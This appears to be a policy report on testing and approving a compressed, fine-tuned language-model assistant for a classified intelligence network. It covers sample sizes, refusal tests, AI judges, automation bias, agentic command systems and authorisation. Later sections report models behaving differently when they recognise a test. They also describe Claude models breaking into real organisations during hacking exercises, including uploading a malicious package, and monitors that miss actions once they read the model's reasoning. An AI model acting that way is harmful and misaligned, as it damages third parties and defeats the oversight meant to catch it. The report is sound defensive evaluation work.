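A version can score measurably lower than the original and still pass. Kübler and colleagues tested an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same size and precision as the assistant, on 20,282 questions. The copy scored 0.61 points lower than the original, with a standard error of 0.14, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But the upper limit on the gap is 0.61 + 1.645 × 0.14, or 0.84 points, so the copy would pass if the allowed margin were one point.

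A wide equivalence margin makes the test easy to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, used a ten-point margin to compare models' scores in the two languages. Four models had statistically detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points, but all four still counted as equivalent. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but an agency could hardly accept one for refusal rates.

### Pairing the questions

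These counts assume that each version gets its own random questions. When both get the same ones, testers can compare the answers question by question, and most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The sample size then depends mainly on d, the share of questions on which one version succeeds and the other fails:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₂ − p₁)² to detect a difference

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / M² to show non-inferiority

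The table gives the number of requests that each version has to answer in the two examples above.

| Aim | Separate questions | Same questions, d = 2% | Same questions, d = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Show that a version with a true 2% failure rate is less than one point worse | 2,400 | 1,200 | 930 |

Pairing reduces the required sample size only to the extent that the two versions fail on the same requests. If their failures were unrelated, d would be nearly 3 percent in the first example and 4 percent in the second, and pairing would not reduce the sample size. Overlap is likely here because the assistant started from the public weights, but refusal training may have reduced it. The agency should plan with a cautious value of d and check it afterwards.

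Testers can analyze the result with McNemar's test, which ignores every request on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that failed a remaining request. If b is the number of requests that only the assistant failed and c is the number that only the public version failed, the difference in failure rates across all n requests is (b − c)/n. When that difference is small, its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

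Suppose the testers use 1,200 requests. If 15 fail only on the assistant and three fail only on the public version, the failure rates differ by one percentage point. Eighteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly less than 1 percent of the time, so the testers can conclude that the assistant is worse. If the counts are nine and seven, the difference is 0.17 points and the standard error is 0.33. The upper limit is then 0.17 + 1.645 × 0.33, or 0.72 points, so the assistant passes if the allowed margin is one point.

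For tests of ability, d is larger and easier to estimate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median d was 12 percent overall, but 4.8 percent among recent Llama releases from one vendor. Equal scores are weak evidence that two models behave alike, because in 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the models got different questions right.

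Some disagreement between the two versions is harmless, but an imbalance between b and c indicates damage. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same 8-billion-weight model twice with the same command, 1.3 percent of the verdicts changed. Moving the model to an older type of chip changed 2.7 percent. These changes occurred even at a temperature of zero, because rounding depends on how the hardware orders its calculations.

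On a knowledge exam where both versions score 88 percent, showing a loss of less than two points takes about 3,300 questions per version if each version gets different questions. If both answer the same questions and d is 5 percent, it takes about 770. Because the assistant has been fine-tuned as well as compressed, it would be safer to plan for a d of 10 percent, which takes 1,550 questions. Singh publishes similar counts for common benchmarks, such as 2,164 for MMLU, a widely used knowledge exam, at a margin of two points. These counts are right for a non-inferiority test, which the agency needs. Singh intends them for *equivalence tests*, which also have to rule out a large improvement, and they are too low for that. The formula gives an equivalence test with that many questions only about 60 percent power, and reaching 80 percent would take almost 40 percent more questions.

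Sometimes the number of questions is fixed, and testers have to ask what they could detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, turn the formula around:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d / n)

With 500 questions and a d of 10 percent, this is 4.0 points. Their trial of 4-bit models used 500 questions per benchmark, and the largest loss was 3.2 points. They did not keep the individual answers, so they could not calculate d or use a paired test. The agency should therefore store every answer from both versions.

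### EdgeRunner 20B and the meaning of a tie

EdgeRunner 20B, the military model from the refusal study, is one of the few defense versions with a published comparison against its public original. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million question-and-answer records made from military documents. They ran both models on six general tests at three levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. They called a result a tie if its p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good models, was 0.05 or higher. Of the 18 comparisons, 17 were ties, and the other was the only significant regression the paper reports.

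One of the ties was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, at medium effort. EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was a relative 27.8 percent higher than gpt-oss-20b's, with standard errors of 25.5 and 21.2. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(25.5² + 21.2²), or 33.2, so the true figure could be from about 37 percent lower to 93 percent higher. That range is probably too wide, because both published errors seem to include the uncertainty in gpt-oss-20b's score, which is then counted twice. The paper's p-value of 0.218 implies a range from about 16 percent lower to 72 percent higher. Both ranges include a slight improvement and a large loss.

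The difference looks smaller in raw counts. The paper gives only relative figures, but ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, and the published numbers are consistent with 43 wrong answers for gpt-oss-20b and 55 for EdgeRunner 20B. That is a difference of one percentage point, with a one-sided upper limit of about 2.4 points. EdgeRunner 20B would pass a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin but fail one with a two-point margin, so whether the result counts as a "tie" depends on the margin chosen.

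The p-value also matches a test for separate samples, although both models answered the same questions. A paired test could have given a different result. Suppose the models disagreed on 30 questions, with gpt-oss-20b right on 21 and EdgeRunner 20B right on nine. The p-value would then be 0.04, and the tie would become a statistically significant loss for EdgeRunner 20B. If they disagreed on 60 questions with the same 12-question gap, the p-value would be about 0.16. Nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth without the individual answers.

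There is no strong sign that the fine-tuning did general harm. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made slightly fewer errors than the original on the other five tests. The claim about GPT-5 is weaker. According to the paper's summary, EdgeRunner 20B "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 on military tests, with two exceptions, but seven of those 12 comparisons were ties. In one of the ties, a 142-question cybersecurity test at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's.

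The six general tests covered science, mathematics, broad knowledge, following instructions and common misconceptions. None measured refusals or harmful behavior. The company measured refusals of military questions in its later study, but a buyer who had only the first paper would have seen 18 favorable-looking results and learned nothing from them about the changes to the assistant that could be most dangerous.

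### Repeated runs and related questions

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run adds noise. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that takes account of this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²ₐ/Kₐ + σ²ᵦ/Kᵦ) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is how much the gap between the versions varies from question to question, σ² is how much one version's score varies when that version answers the same question repeatedly, and K is the number of runs per question. The subscripts stand for the two versions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs cannot reduce ω², so beyond some point only adding new questions makes smaller differences detectable.

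Some tests benefit more from additional questions, and others from repeated runs of the same questions. NIST compared two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about a table of data, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but some questions were much harder than others. The models were less consistent when judging logical arguments, so repeated runs would help more there. NIST used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. This method often gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions. An agency without a statistician can use averages and paired differences instead.

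Testers should use the same temperature that analysts will use. Lowering it to make the answers steadier can shift the score and even increase the variation between questions. For dangerous requests, testers must decide what counts as a failure. If the assistant complies one time in ten, a user who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting an answer. Counting a request as a failure if the assistant complies in any of ten runs is stricter than averaging the runs, and probably better suited to requests about chemical weapons.

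Repeated answers to one question should not be counted as independent questions, and neither should questions that share a source. If the assistant misreads a report, it may get all ten questions about that report wrong. To correct for shared sources, Miller takes each pair of questions about the same source and multiplies their scores' deviations from the average. He adds up these products, divides by n², where n is the number of questions, and adds the result to the squared standard error. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

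For planning, a simpler formula is enough. With m questions per group and a correlation r between their results,

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

A thousand questions about 100 reports provide about as much information as 270 independent questions if answers about the same report have a correlation of 0.3. Safety tests have the same weakness. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests about nerve agents are much closer to ten independent trials than to 300, so the 1 percent bound does not hold for them. The agency needs requests that cover different nerve agents and production steps and that ask in different ways.

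### Many tests at once

If testers look for a drop on 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Testers usually correct for this with the Holm method. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. EdgeRunner 20B's single loss, on grade-school mathematics at low effort, had a p-value of 0.037. With 18 comparisons, it would have needed a p-value of 0.0028 or less to count as significant, so the loss may have been due to chance.

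The correction also makes real faults harder to find. An average over all tests can hide a drop in one subject. Kübler and colleagues found an 8-bit model whose pooled score had barely moved (p = 0.21), while a test aimed at the largest single drop gave a p-value of 0.014. When the agency is looking for faults, it can treat every drop found without the correction as a lead and repeat that test with fresh questions.

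If the assistant must pass all ten non-inferiority tests to be approved, no correction for multiple testing is necessary, because a version that is unacceptable on any one test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test. However, this rule can easily reject a good version. With 80 percent power per test, an assistant exactly as good as the public version would pass ten independent tests only 11 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 98 percent power on each test, which requires more than twice as many questions, so it is better to run a few tests that matter than many small ones.

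### What to settle before testing

Once testers have a result, they can nearly always find a margin that it satisfies. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) is more open than most, and states that its three-point margin was chosen after the data were collected. It also shows that the choice of method can determine whether a result counts as significant. For two of its models, one reasonable calculation gave a corrected p-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 limit.

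The official who will accept the risk should set the margin, because it is a judgment about harm, not statistics. From a base failure rate of 2 percent, a margin of one percentage point allows 50 percent more failures, or 100 more in every 10,000 harmful requests. The number of questions needed rises with the inverse square of the margin, so a half-point margin takes four times as many as a one-point margin. For chemical and biological weapons, the agency should set an absolute limit, such as two failures in 628 trials, instead of comparing the versions, because an assistant no worse than a weak public version is still weak.

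The test plan should also specify the exact prompt. Zhuang and colleagues found that three ways of laying out the same exam questions changed scores by 2 to 10 points, as much as or more than any effect of compression they saw. They used only 50 questions per layout, so some of that difference was chance. Besides the prompt and the margin, the plan needs the hashes of both versions, the number of questions and runs, the assumed d, the statistical test, and a rule for blank or cut-off answers.

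Official guidance covers part of the test design. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on automated testing in January 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and Britain, recommended in *Best Practice* (2026) that testers register their plan before testing, calculate statistical power, and keep the questions used to adjust prompts separate from those used for the final score. *Best Practice* doesn't cover refusal tests, which the agency needs most, so the agency has to adapt the advice to them.

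### Grading on a closed network

A program can easily grade multiple-choice answers, although the grading can still go wrong. When Singh changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's text, the score on a mathematics test rose from 23 to 57 percent. Summaries and refusals need a reader, usually an AI judge when there are thousands of answers. The answers may contain classified text, so the judge has to run on the closed network too. The EdgeRunner team used Selene 1, a judge with 70 billion weights compressed to 8 bits. A judge of that size takes up as much memory as the assistant.

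Judges can misgrade military content. In the refusal study, FitzGerald and colleagues first had the judge grade every response by itself, and it marked many full answers as refusals or deflections. The dangerous content had usually triggered the judge's own safety training and diverted it from grading, so they added the software search for refusal phrases that runs before the judge. In their study, the error made models look less helpful. It would be much worse in a test of chemical weapons refusals, because a model that gave a working recipe would pass if the judge labeled its answer a refusal.

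Three judges agreed with each other on 98.6 to 99.4 percent of the responses they graded. The team concluded that the choice of judge made little difference. However, it had not yet compared the judges' grades with human labels, and judges with similar safety training can make the same mistakes.

Even a small error rate in the judge matters when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant complies with 12 of 1,200 harmful requests, and the judge catches 11 of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the refusals. The judge then reports 35 failures, or 2.9 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent. Using the same judge for both versions removes only some of this error. The assistant's answers contain more military language, so the judge may misclassify them more often than the public version's.

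The international network recommends checking judges against human grades on a representative sample. Pairing reduces the number of answers people need to grade. With 1,200 requests and a d of 1.5 percent, the versions disagree on about 18, and a cleared specialist can read both answers to all of them in an afternoon, without knowing which version wrote which. The specialist should also read a random sample of the requests where the judge graded both answers the same, since a mistake about both answers would not show up among the 18. For chemical and biological weapons, people should read all 628 answers, because even if a sample of 300 contained no grading errors, the true error rate could still be 1 percent, as high as the failure limit.

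## Testing the whole system with its users

An assistant that compares well with the public version can still lead analysts to write worse reports. The search program may retrieve last year's edition of a document, which the model then summarizes accurately. Or analysts may stop reading the originals and miss a sentence that the summary omits. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem, so the department's rules also require operational testing with typical users.

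A rough formula shows how much depends on the analysts. If e is the share of statements that the assistant gets wrong, and c is the share of those errors that analysts correct, then

error rate in finished reports = e × (1 − c)

If 5 percent of a model's statements are wrong and analysts catch 60 percent of those errors, 2 percent of the statements in finished reports are wrong. If a better model gets only 3 percent wrong, but analysts come to trust it and catch only 20 percent of the errors, the error rate in finished reports rises to 2.4 percent.

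### How often people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. A user may act on a wrong answer, or may miss a problem because the system did not mention it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for the first kind of error among 236 West Point cadets, who were training to be US Army officers. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per image to judge from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, labeled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same exercise in 2022.

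In the easier rounds, where the image contained enough detail to check the advice, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. In general, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians, though the paper gives two sets of rates, 6.5 percent against 11.6 in one place and 14 against 23 in another. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when they read that the AI had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when they read that it was still in testing, while this information made almost no difference to how often civilians switched.

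Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill is a simpler explanation, since people who already know the answer have less reason to take advice. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice images right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The most useful result for the agency is the effect of the label. If the agency tells analysts that the assistant is "extensively tested", they will probably follow it more often, so the description should specify which tasks the tests covered.

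Professional experience only partly protects users from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. Weighing ambiguous intelligence reports is probably more like reading mammograms than matching wing shapes, so the cadets' results may be too encouraging.

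Some users instead trust AI too little. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports that 57 computer science students tended to disagree with recommendations from Dutch government cyber threat reports when the researchers attributed them to AI. Rejecting good advice can be deadly too. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. An operational test should therefore count both the good answers that analysts reject and the bad ones they accept.

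The layout of the screen can also affect the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An analyst who has to open a second program to see a source will probably check fewer citations than one who can click on it.

### An operational test of the assistant

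The agency could recruit 20 analysts, some new and some experienced, and have each work ten shifts with the assistant and ten without it, in random order. Without the unaided shifts, testers could not tell whether the assistant caused an error or the analyst would have made it anyway.

The assignments should be real tasks whose answers the agency has since confirmed, such as judging within three hours whether a foreign port was preparing for a naval deployment. Analysts would work with a copy of the classified library as it stood when each task was first assigned. Testers should leave out assignments that appeared in the 40,000 reports used for fine-tuning.

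Some assignments should have poor information. Testers can remove a week of reports, include an unreadable scan, or supply two reports that put the same ship in different ports. They can also plant a false report, or a document with hidden instructions for the assistant to omit a certain unit. The assistant should point out the gap or conflict. If it doesn't, testers can see whether the analyst notices.

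To measure how often analysts catch errors, test software can alter some of the assistant's correct answers by changing a date, dropping a caveat or citing a document that does not support the claim. The errors must be rare, because people who see a mistake every few minutes become unusually careful. They should also start only after a run of good answers, as in the mammogram experiment. If testers alter 5 percent of answers, they need 4,000 answers to get 200 errors, or 20 answers per analyst per shift. A supervisor must keep every test report out of circulation.

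Suppose the analysts catch 170 of the 200 errors, or 85 percent, and the agency requires at least 80 percent. If the 200 results were independent, the one-sided lower confidence limit would be about 81 percent, and the system would pass. But each analyst supplied ten results, and a careless analyst will miss many errors, so the results are not independent. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the effective sample size falls to 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105. The lower limit is then about 79 percent, and the system narrowly fails. Recruiting more analysts would help more than giving the same 20 analysts more errors to find.

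Testers should also record how long each report takes and how often analysts open the cited sources, because time saved by skipping source checks is not an improvement. They should count how many correct statements analysts change to wrong ones.

### Agents in command and control

The assistant answers one question at a time and can only read documents, but the department is also building systems that work toward a goal over many steps. In June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". It builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department said Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and promised "rigorous testing, operational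 evaluation and oversight", but did not describe the tests. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support a promise like this. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

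*Specifiability* means that testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose test cases. They assume they can sort its behavior into classes and sample from each, that they know its inputs, and that its tools and connections are fixed. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance team, and the other is screening the main force, which would lose that protection an hour before it goes into action. A tester who files both moves under "unit reassignment" might test only the harmless move. An agent also chooses which sources to consult, so changing one test condition may change everything it reads.

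*Stability* covers repeatable behavior, evidence that stays current until someone declares a change, and a fixed objective. Small variations add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without error only 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Memory can make test evidence outdated. An agent that tracks ships for successive watch officers may store its own guesses alongside real sightings. After a month it can behave differently from the system that was tested, although the software version is the same and no rule calls for a new test. Its objective can shift too. If the agent reorders its priorities, an observer may be unable to tell whether it is responding to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent.

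*Composability* is the assumption that tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole. This assumption would fail if three agents produced sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance that assumed different timetables. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with under 3 percent of harmful requests when attacked separately, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43 percent of the time.

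*Supervisability* requires an operator who understands what the system is doing and has the authority and time to stop it. Agents can produce recommendations faster than staff can examine them, so staff may begin to approve them automatically. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

The paper concludes that the public record does not support the broad claim that such a system will behave in use as it did in testing. It proposes ten narrower claims that testers may be able to support as methods mature.

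| Group | Narrower claims | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent is reliable in one stated role and setting. Testers can recognize a bad plan even if the final answer looks right. Software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they happen | Scenarios sampled from the stated setting, review of each step, a program that blocks forbidden actions | An enemy can create conditions outside the stated setting |
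| Stability | Testers can tell a real change from normal variation and trace its cause. Corrections reach all the stored information they affect in time | Repeated runs from the same starting memory, replays, comparison with a frozen copy | Few systems record where each stored item came from |
| Composability | Testers can measure how the whole group differs from its parts, observe messages between agents, trace failures and detect unexpected group behavior | Attacks on the complete group, deliberate faults in messages | In seven of ten recent designs, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs |
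| Supervisability | None assessed | Tests with human operators | Needs a stable measure of the system's performance first |

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. They inferred the problems from published methods and the general properties of agents, and classified programs may have better methods. Designers can also restore some of the assumptions by clearing an agent's memory or fixing its list of tools, though this makes the agent less useful. The gap on supervisability matters most for Agent Network, because the department's main reassurance is that commanders make every decision. That is weak evidence that commanders control the system if nobody has tested whether they can spot a bad option in the time available.

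The analysts' assistant avoids most of these difficulties because it has one read-only tool and no memory between sessions. But it chooses its own passages from the library, so testers still need its logs. If the agency later adds memory or tools that can take actions, the existing test results will be much weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves.

### Models that recognize tests

A realistic test can still mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored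 highest. These scores measure what models can do when asked, but models may not consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

How often models show signs of recognizing a test without being asked varies widely between tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding of internal signals consistent with recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In dangerous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, models wrote that they suspected a test in 19 percent of single-question episodes and 6 percent of longer episodes in which they acted and saw the results. Most of the suspicious episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion and 39 percent of the others.

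If the suspicion caused the whole difference, a test would understate the danger. With suspicion in a share a of episodes,

measured unsafe rate = a × 24% + (1 − a) × 39%

so a model that suspected a test half the time would appear unsafe in 31.5 percent of episodes, when the rate in real use might be 39. But the scenarios that look most artificial may also be those in which the danger is most obvious, which would produce the same pattern.

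Other evidence on the effect is conflicting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behavior. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely even when they never mention a test.

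Once the agency has records of real use, it can check its own tests with the same sorting exercise. A score near 0.5 would suggest that the tests look like ordinary work. The test records and the real-use records should both come from the assistant itself, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a record appeared depended partly on which model wrote it.

### The 2026 test incidents

Models do not always behave better when they treat a situation as a test. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the first three in detail. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They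 ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was given the task of retrieving a secret from a fictional company's computer. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it mostly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and they judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1 percent that way.

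Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote, but did not significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public system stopped the upload. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When reruns gave it more evidence that the company was real, the share of runs that touched the company's systems stayed at about two-thirds. A banner forbidding access reduced that share to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

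Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke misconduct. The models were also right when they called the environment fake. Still, Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem, and none of them had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

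This is a company's account of its own models, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. Such incidents can also begin without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

### Closed networks and test ranges

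A classified network can look much like one of these exercises. It has no internet connection, its systems may have code names, and staff use it to rehearse invented crises. The model's training data may be a year or more old, so today's date will seem to be in the future. One of the models in the incidents wrote that it might be inside a sealed replica of the world with a future date. An agent that mistook a live military network for an exercise could delete real records or send real orders. The assistant can only read, so a careless or invented answer is the more likely harm.

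The incidents don't show how often this would happen on a classified network, but the agency can test for it with little effort. Testers can give the assistant the same requests marked as an exercise, marked as live, and unmarked, then compare the answers. The system prompt should specify what the assistant is allowed to do, whether or not the situation is real, because Opus 4.7 responded to limits on its authority and not to evidence that the situation was real. For agents, the software should repeat the limits before each consequential action and block any action outside them.

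The air gap does not isolate a test range either. It separates the range from the internet, but the neighboring machines may be live classified systems. An agency that tests agents should take these precautions:

1. Block all outgoing connections by default. Before each run, try to reach an outside system from every machine in the range, including the targets. One Claude model got out through its targets, which had internet access.
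2. Use copied documents and invented passwords, so that anything the agent steals is worthless elsewhere.
3. List the systems that the agent may touch, and give it a working command to end the task. In the fourth incident, the model tried to quit eight times, but the command failed. When Anthropic gave another of the models a working exit in reruns, it always quit within four turns of finding its original target gone.
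4. Run a monitor that sees the agent's actions without its reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations, and about 50 percent when it could not.
5. End each run after a fixed time. The runs in the incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

### Fielding in stages

Even a good operational test lasts only weeks and involves only a few dozen people, so the agency should expand the assistant's use gradually, starting with unclassified, low-stakes work, as Pistillo and Stix propose. They also recommend repeating tests for sabotage, lying and deliberate underperformance under realistic conditions, because a model that passed them in a laboratory may act differently with real data and wider permissions. The table applies this approach to the assistant, using invented limits.

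| Stage | Use | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unclassified twin | Twenty analysts work with open documents. Nothing enters official reports | The lower limit on the share of planted errors caught is at least 80 percent |
| 2. Copied classified library | Analysts repeat finished assignments on an isolated part of the classified network | Reports have no more serious errors than unaided ones, within a margin set beforehand. At most two failures in 628 requests for chemical or biological weapons help |
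| 3. Parallel running | For four weeks, analysts finish live reports before they see the assistant's answers | The assistant's serious error rate is no more than one point above its rate in stage 2 |
| 4. Limited use | Twenty analysts use it for routine summaries, and a colleague checks each one against the sources | After eight weeks, analysts still meet the 80 percent limit and open at least half of the cited sources |
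| 5. Wider use | All trained analysts use it for summaries, but not to choose targets | Any new task or tool starts again at stage 2 |

If the assistant fails to meet a limit, it returns to developmental testing. Comparing stages 2 and 3 is especially informative because a much higher error rate on live questions would mean that the test assignments were too easy or that the assistant behaves differently outside the test.

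In Stage 4, testers have to measure analysts' vigilance without putting false statements into real intelligence. They can slip old assignments with planted errors into the normal queue, and a supervisor can withdraw the finished reports. The eight weeks matter because analysts are likely to be most careful when the tool is new.

These stages would take several months, far longer than the department's 30-day target. The agency could partly meet the target by giving analysts the unclassified twin for work on open sources as soon as the twin passes stage 1. Analysts would get a current model quickly, and the agency would learn how they use it before the model handles classified information.

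## Approving the system for a classified network

In stage 2 of this plan, analysts try the assistant on an isolated part of the classified network, and even this test requires an official's permission. Regular use requires an *authority to operate* (ATO), a senior official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system on a given network. The decision is mainly about cybersecurity, so an assistant that writes poor summaries can still receive an ATO.

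### The steps to an ATO

The Defense Department uses a process called the Risk Management Framework. In its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, DoD (2025) explains how to apply the process to AI. Intelligence agencies follow their own directive on information risk, but the basic steps are the same. For the analysts' assistant they would be:

1. **Categorize the system.** The agency lists the information that the assistant handles and rates the harm from losing each of three properties as low, moderate or high. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can read the information, *integrity* that nobody has improperly altered it, and *availability* that users can reach it when they need it. With 1.2 million classified documents in the library, confidentiality would probably rate high. Availability might rate low, because analysts can read the documents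 without the assistant.
2. **Select the controls.** A control is a security measure, such as giving each user only the permissions the job requires. NIST's catalog, Special Publication 800-53, has more than 1,000 controls and variations, and a government committee specifies which ones each rating calls for. The agency can change the selection if it records the reasons in its security plan.
3. **Put the controls in place.** Engineers might log every question, restrict who can add documents, and check the hash of the weights whenever the server starts.
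4. **Assess them.** An assessor inspects settings, interviews staff, scans for known software flaws and tries to break in. If engineers then repair the server software, they have to retest the model in case the repair affected it.
5. **Decide.** The *authorizing official* reads the evidence and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. Any serious flaw that remains goes into a *plan of action and milestones*, a list of faults with deadlines for fixing them, and the official has to justify running the system in the meantime.
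6. **Monitor.** Staff keep scanning the system and review its controls at least once a year.

A program that skipped steps or has too little evidence can still get an authorization to operate (ATO) with conditions. A conditional ATO can therefore cover a carefully tested system with known limits or a rushed one, so an agency told that a product "has an ATO" should ask to see the conditions.

The approval decision covers everything inside a stated boundary. If the agency later connected the assistant to a messaging system outside that boundary, the agency would need a separate agreement describing the connection.

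### Adding a model to an approved system

The servers and software that run a model need an authorization to operate (ATO), but under the department's AI guide, "AI models do not need an ATO". The model instead goes through a shorter cybersecurity assessment, and staff add the results to the evidence for the larger system. Adding a model to an approved system usually requires no new authorization, although the authorizing official can require one, and should if the risk has changed.

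This saves time, since installing a new model does not make the servers less secure. But replacing one company's model with another's can then count as a change of component, even though it changes the answers analysts receive. A scan for known software flaws would not detect that a model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse.

DoD also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. This is partly reasonable, because a network security specialist is poorly placed to judge intelligence summaries. But the guide does not name anyone else who must accept the risk of bad answers before the system goes live. It refers readers to the department's separate toolkit on responsible AI, and each organization sets its own tolerance for risk.

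### Reusing another agency's approval

*Reciprocity* means accepting another organization's existing security evidence instead of repeating the assessment. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, comes close to requiring this. Software platforms must share their evidence, including remaining risks, in a standard format, and authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity". The instruction does not change the Director of National Intelligence's authority over intelligence systems, so it may not bind the agency in this example.

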